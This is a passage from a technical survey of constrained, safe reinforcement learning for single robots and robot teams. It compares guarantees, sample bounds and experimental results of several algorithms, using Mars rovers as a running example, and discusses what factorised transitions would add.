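| SS-MARL | 2.06, 100% | 4.11, 93% | 7.00, 3% |
| InforMARL | 3.93, 98% | 11.65, 52% | 14.03, 0% |
| MACPO | 7.72, 87% | 23.52, 0% | 38.20, 0% |

SS-MARL stayed within its limits of 3, 6 and 9 if these costs are totals for the team, but exceeded the limit every time if they are costs per agent. MACPO exceeded the limit on either reading. In theory it satisfies the constraints at every update, but that guarantee assumes exact knowledge of expected costs, so it helps little when a neural network has to estimate them.

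Du and colleagues also transferred a policy trained with three agents to a team of 96, without further training. Over 90% of test runs succeeded, and each agent had fewer than five collisions per episode of 200 steps. This is a promising way to limit damage during learning, because only three agents risk collisions while the policy is trained. But the limit still allows one collision per agent per episode, which is too many for robots that a collision could destroy, such as Mars rovers.

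### Safety at every moment, with known dynamics

None of these methods needs a model of the dynamics, because the agents learn what a move does by making it. But to avoid dangerous moves, an agent must predict their outcomes beforehand. Three recent single-agent results show what such an agent can guarantee, depending on what it knows.

*Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach of SafeMDP and GoOSE to realistic motion. A car, for example, can't move freely from cell to cell because it has momentum and a limited turning circle. The paper assumes that the robot's dynamics are known exactly, but that the safety function $q$, which must be at least 0 at every moment, is unknown. The robot starts in a region where it can remain safely. It then looks for any path that leads to an uncertain spot and back to such a region, staying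 where the lower confidence bound on $q$ is at least 0.

The number of measurements has a simple limit. Let $w$ be the gap between the upper and lower confidence bounds at the spot where the robot takes a measurement. Standard results about GPs show that the sum of $w^2$ over $n$ measurements is at most $C\beta_n\gamma_n$, where $\sqrt{\beta_n}$ is the confidence multiplier, $\gamma_n$ is the information capacity and $C$ depends on the noise. If the robot measures only where $w$ is at least $\varepsilon$, each measurement adds at least $\varepsilon^2$ to that sum, so

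$$n\,\varepsilon^2\le C\,\beta_n\gamma_n.$$

The new limit doesn't include the number of cells, unlike the limit for SafeMDP. In the earlier example with 1,000 cells, GoOSE's limit was about 11 million measurements. With the same noise, accuracy and information capacity, the new limit is about 10,800.

With probability at least $1-p$, where $p$ is the permitted chance of failure, the robot is safe at all times. It also finds all the ground that it could reach and return from if it knew $q$ to within $\varepsilon$. This second guarantee requires that the robot can get up to the edge of the ground it knows to be safe. Prajapat and colleagues give a counterexample in which a pendulum can swing only anticlockwise. The pendulum would have to approach an obstacle to locate it, and by then it could no longer turn back. They show that the condition holds for many real machines, including cars and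 drones.

### When the agent doesn't know how it moves

The Mars rovers know their dynamics but not which ground is dangerous. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, reverse this. Their agent knows the reward and cost of every state and action, but has to learn its dynamics

$$s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t)+\text{noise}.$$

ActSafe models $f$ with a GP, which gives it a set of plausible dynamics. It counts a policy as safe if the expected cost per episode is within the limit under all plausible dynamics. ActSafe repeatedly runs the safe policy that leads through the most uncertain situations, which shrinks the set of plausible dynamics and reveals more safe policies. After a fixed number of episodes, it switches to maximising the reward.

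The agent needs a safe seed, which here consists of policies instead of places. As and colleagues also assume a smooth $f$ with a bounded kernel norm, a known level of Gaussian noise and a smooth cost function. With high probability, every policy then meets the limit on expected cost in every episode. The agent also finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best one it can reach by expanding the safe set $m$ times, once the number of episodes $n$ satisfies

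$$\frac{n}{\beta_n^4\,\gamma_n}\ge\frac{(m+1)\,H^6\,C}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps per episode, $\beta_n$ is now the confidence multiplier itself and $C$ collects the remaining constants. For episodes of 50 steps, $H^6$ alone is 15.6 billion.

The expansion is also very slow in theory. SafeMDP certifies a cell if the cell is close enough to a safe one, and ActSafe certifies a policy if it acts similarly enough to a safe policy. Suppose a safe policy's cost is 0.05 below the limit, an episode has 50 steps with costs of up to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the Lipschitz constants are 1. ActSafe can then certify only policies whose actions differ from the safe policy's by up to about two millionths of a unit. The practical version of ActSafe skips this comparison and calculates the worst plausible cost of any policy it considers.

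In small tests on two standard control problems, balancing a pendulum and a pole on a cart, ActSafe incurred no costs in ten episodes of exploration. A version that used the average of the plausible dynamics did incur costs, so the caution was necessary, but it reduced ActSafe's reward. In larger tests, the agent saw only camera images, and neural networks replaced the GP. The agent first collected data for 200,000 steps without having to be safe, and then violated its constraints far less than competing methods did. As and colleagues compare the initial phase to supervised practice, but such practice requires a place where mistakes are harmless.

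### Zero violation, on average

*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) went further and let the dynamics, rewards and costs all be unknown. There are finitely many states and actions, and the agent may have several objectives, such as speed and low energy consumption. It must know one policy whose expected cost $c_0$ is strictly below the limit $c$, and it must know $c_0$.

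At the start of each episode, the agent has a new policy it would like to try, and its data imply that the policy's expected cost is at most $U$. If $U$ is above the limit, the agent follows the known safe policy instead with probability

$$\psi=\frac{U-c}{U-c_0}.$$

With $c=0.05$, $c_0=0.01$ and $U=0.25$, the agent follows the safe policy with probability 83% and the new one with probability 17%. The expected cost is then at most $0.83\times0.01+0.17\times0.25$, or about 0.05. As the agent gathers data, $U$ falls, so it can try new policies more often.

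With high probability, this gives zero constraint violation in every episode, but the constraint applies only to expected cost. In the first episode the agent has no data, so it has to assume that the new policy, which picks actions at random, costs 1 at every step. For episodes of 50 steps, $\psi$ is 99.92%, so the agent acts completely at random with a probability of 0.08%, and this counts as zero violation. The method also has a version that limits the cost at each step, but again only in expectation, so a limit of 0.05 would allow a 5% chance of being in a hollow at every step. The limit can't be zero, because the known policy's cost has to be strictly below it.

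The price of safety appears in the bound on how far the final policy falls short of the best safe one. After $K$ episodes, the dominant term is roughly

$$\left(\frac{H}{c-c_0}\right)^2H^3\,|S|^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{|A|}{K}},$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. With 100 states, four actions and the numbers above, it drops below the largest possible shortfall only after about $6\times10^{25}$ episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The bound does show that the shortfall halves if the agent learns for four times as long, and that a safe policy close to the limit makes learning much slower.

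If the agent knows a safe policy but not its cost, it can run that policy until it has a good enough estimate of the cost. If it knows no safe policy, Li and colleagues can guarantee only that the total violation stays below a constant, however long the agent continues. This may be fine for a company with a monthly budget, but a rover that has to find its first safe policy by trial and error may not survive the violations.

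| | Prajapat and colleagues | As and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | safety function | dynamics | dynamics, rewards and costs |
| Starting knowledge | a region where the robot can remain safely | some safe policies | one strictly safe policy and its cost |
| Safety guarantee | every moment | expected cost per episode | expected cost per episode or at given steps |
| States | continuous | continuous | finite |

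### Very large teams

Safe-M3-UCRL, an algorithm by Jusup and colleagues (2023), learns unknown dynamics for teams so large that a single agent barely affects the whole. It describes the team by its distribution over states. For 1,000 identical rovers on 100 cells, it needs 100 fractions instead of one of $100^{1000}$ joint states. The safety constraint applies to this distribution, and the algorithm tightens it more when the learned model is more uncertain. If no cell may hold more than 2% of the rovers, and the prediction could be off by half a percentage point, the team has to plan for at most 1.5% in any cell.

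This works for limiting congestion but not for preventing collisions. A cell with 2% of the team contains 20 rovers, and the distribution doesn't show whether any of them are touching.

### What independent movement would add

The single-agent results don't cover teams, and the constrained methods for teams don't assume factorised transitions. These papers therefore don't prove what factorised transitions would contribute, which has to be inferred from the product formula.

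The clearest benefit is that each rover could learn its own dynamics. Three rovers with 100 cells and four moves have 64 million combinations of joint states and joint moves, but each rover has only 400 combinations of its own. After 40,000 steps, a rover has tried each of its 400 combinations 100 times on average, while the team has tried fewer than one in a thousand of the joint combinations. Combining the models loses little accuracy. If each rover's predicted distribution is within a total variation distance of 0.01 of the true one, the joint prediction is within 0.03.

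Identical rovers could also pool their data, which would give them 300 trials per combination and shrink the error by a factor of about 1.7. Scoop-LSVI's regret bound shows a similar gain for agents in separate worlds. SS-MARL offers some evidence for sharing, though its agents share a policy rather than a dynamics model. With three agents, its final cost was 2.06 with one common network and 3.90 with separate networks. But pooling is dangerous if the rovers only seem identical, because a rover with a worn wheel would get high-confidence predictions that describe the other two.

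Separate learning also can't detect that the transitions fail to factorise. Suppose each of two rovers slips on 10% of its moves, and they collide exactly when both slip at once. Their separate models predict a collision risk of 1%. If every slip comes from a gust of wind that makes both rovers slip, the true risk is 10%. Each model is still perfectly accurate about its own rover, so only data on both rovers together would reveal the mistake.

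Constraints on individual rovers would be easier to satisfy. If a rover's policy and cost depend only on its own position, the other rovers can't affect its expected cost. Each rover could then run a method such as ActSafe by itself, and the bound used for MACPO would involve only that rover's divergence.

A constraint on the joint state would still require coordination. Suppose two rovers independently enter a narrow pass with probability 20% each, so both are in it with probability 4%, and the limit on this joint probability is 5%. Either rover alone could raise its probability to 24%, since $0.24\times0.20=4.8\%$, but if both do so, the joint probability is 5.8%. They could update in sequence, as in MACPO, but the second rover's cost estimate would have to include the first rover's new policy. They could also agree in advance that neither will exceed 22%, which is safe but leaves some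 of the allowed risk unused whenever one rover has no use for the pass.

Li and colleagues' way of mixing policies would also need coordination. Suppose the known safe policy keeps rover 1 in the west and rover 2 in the east, and the new policy swaps them. Both policies avoid collisions. But if each rover chooses a policy separately, both may end up in the same half of the map, which neither policy's cost estimate covers. The rovers would have to make one random choice for the whole team, for example by using a list of random numbers they agree on before setting out.
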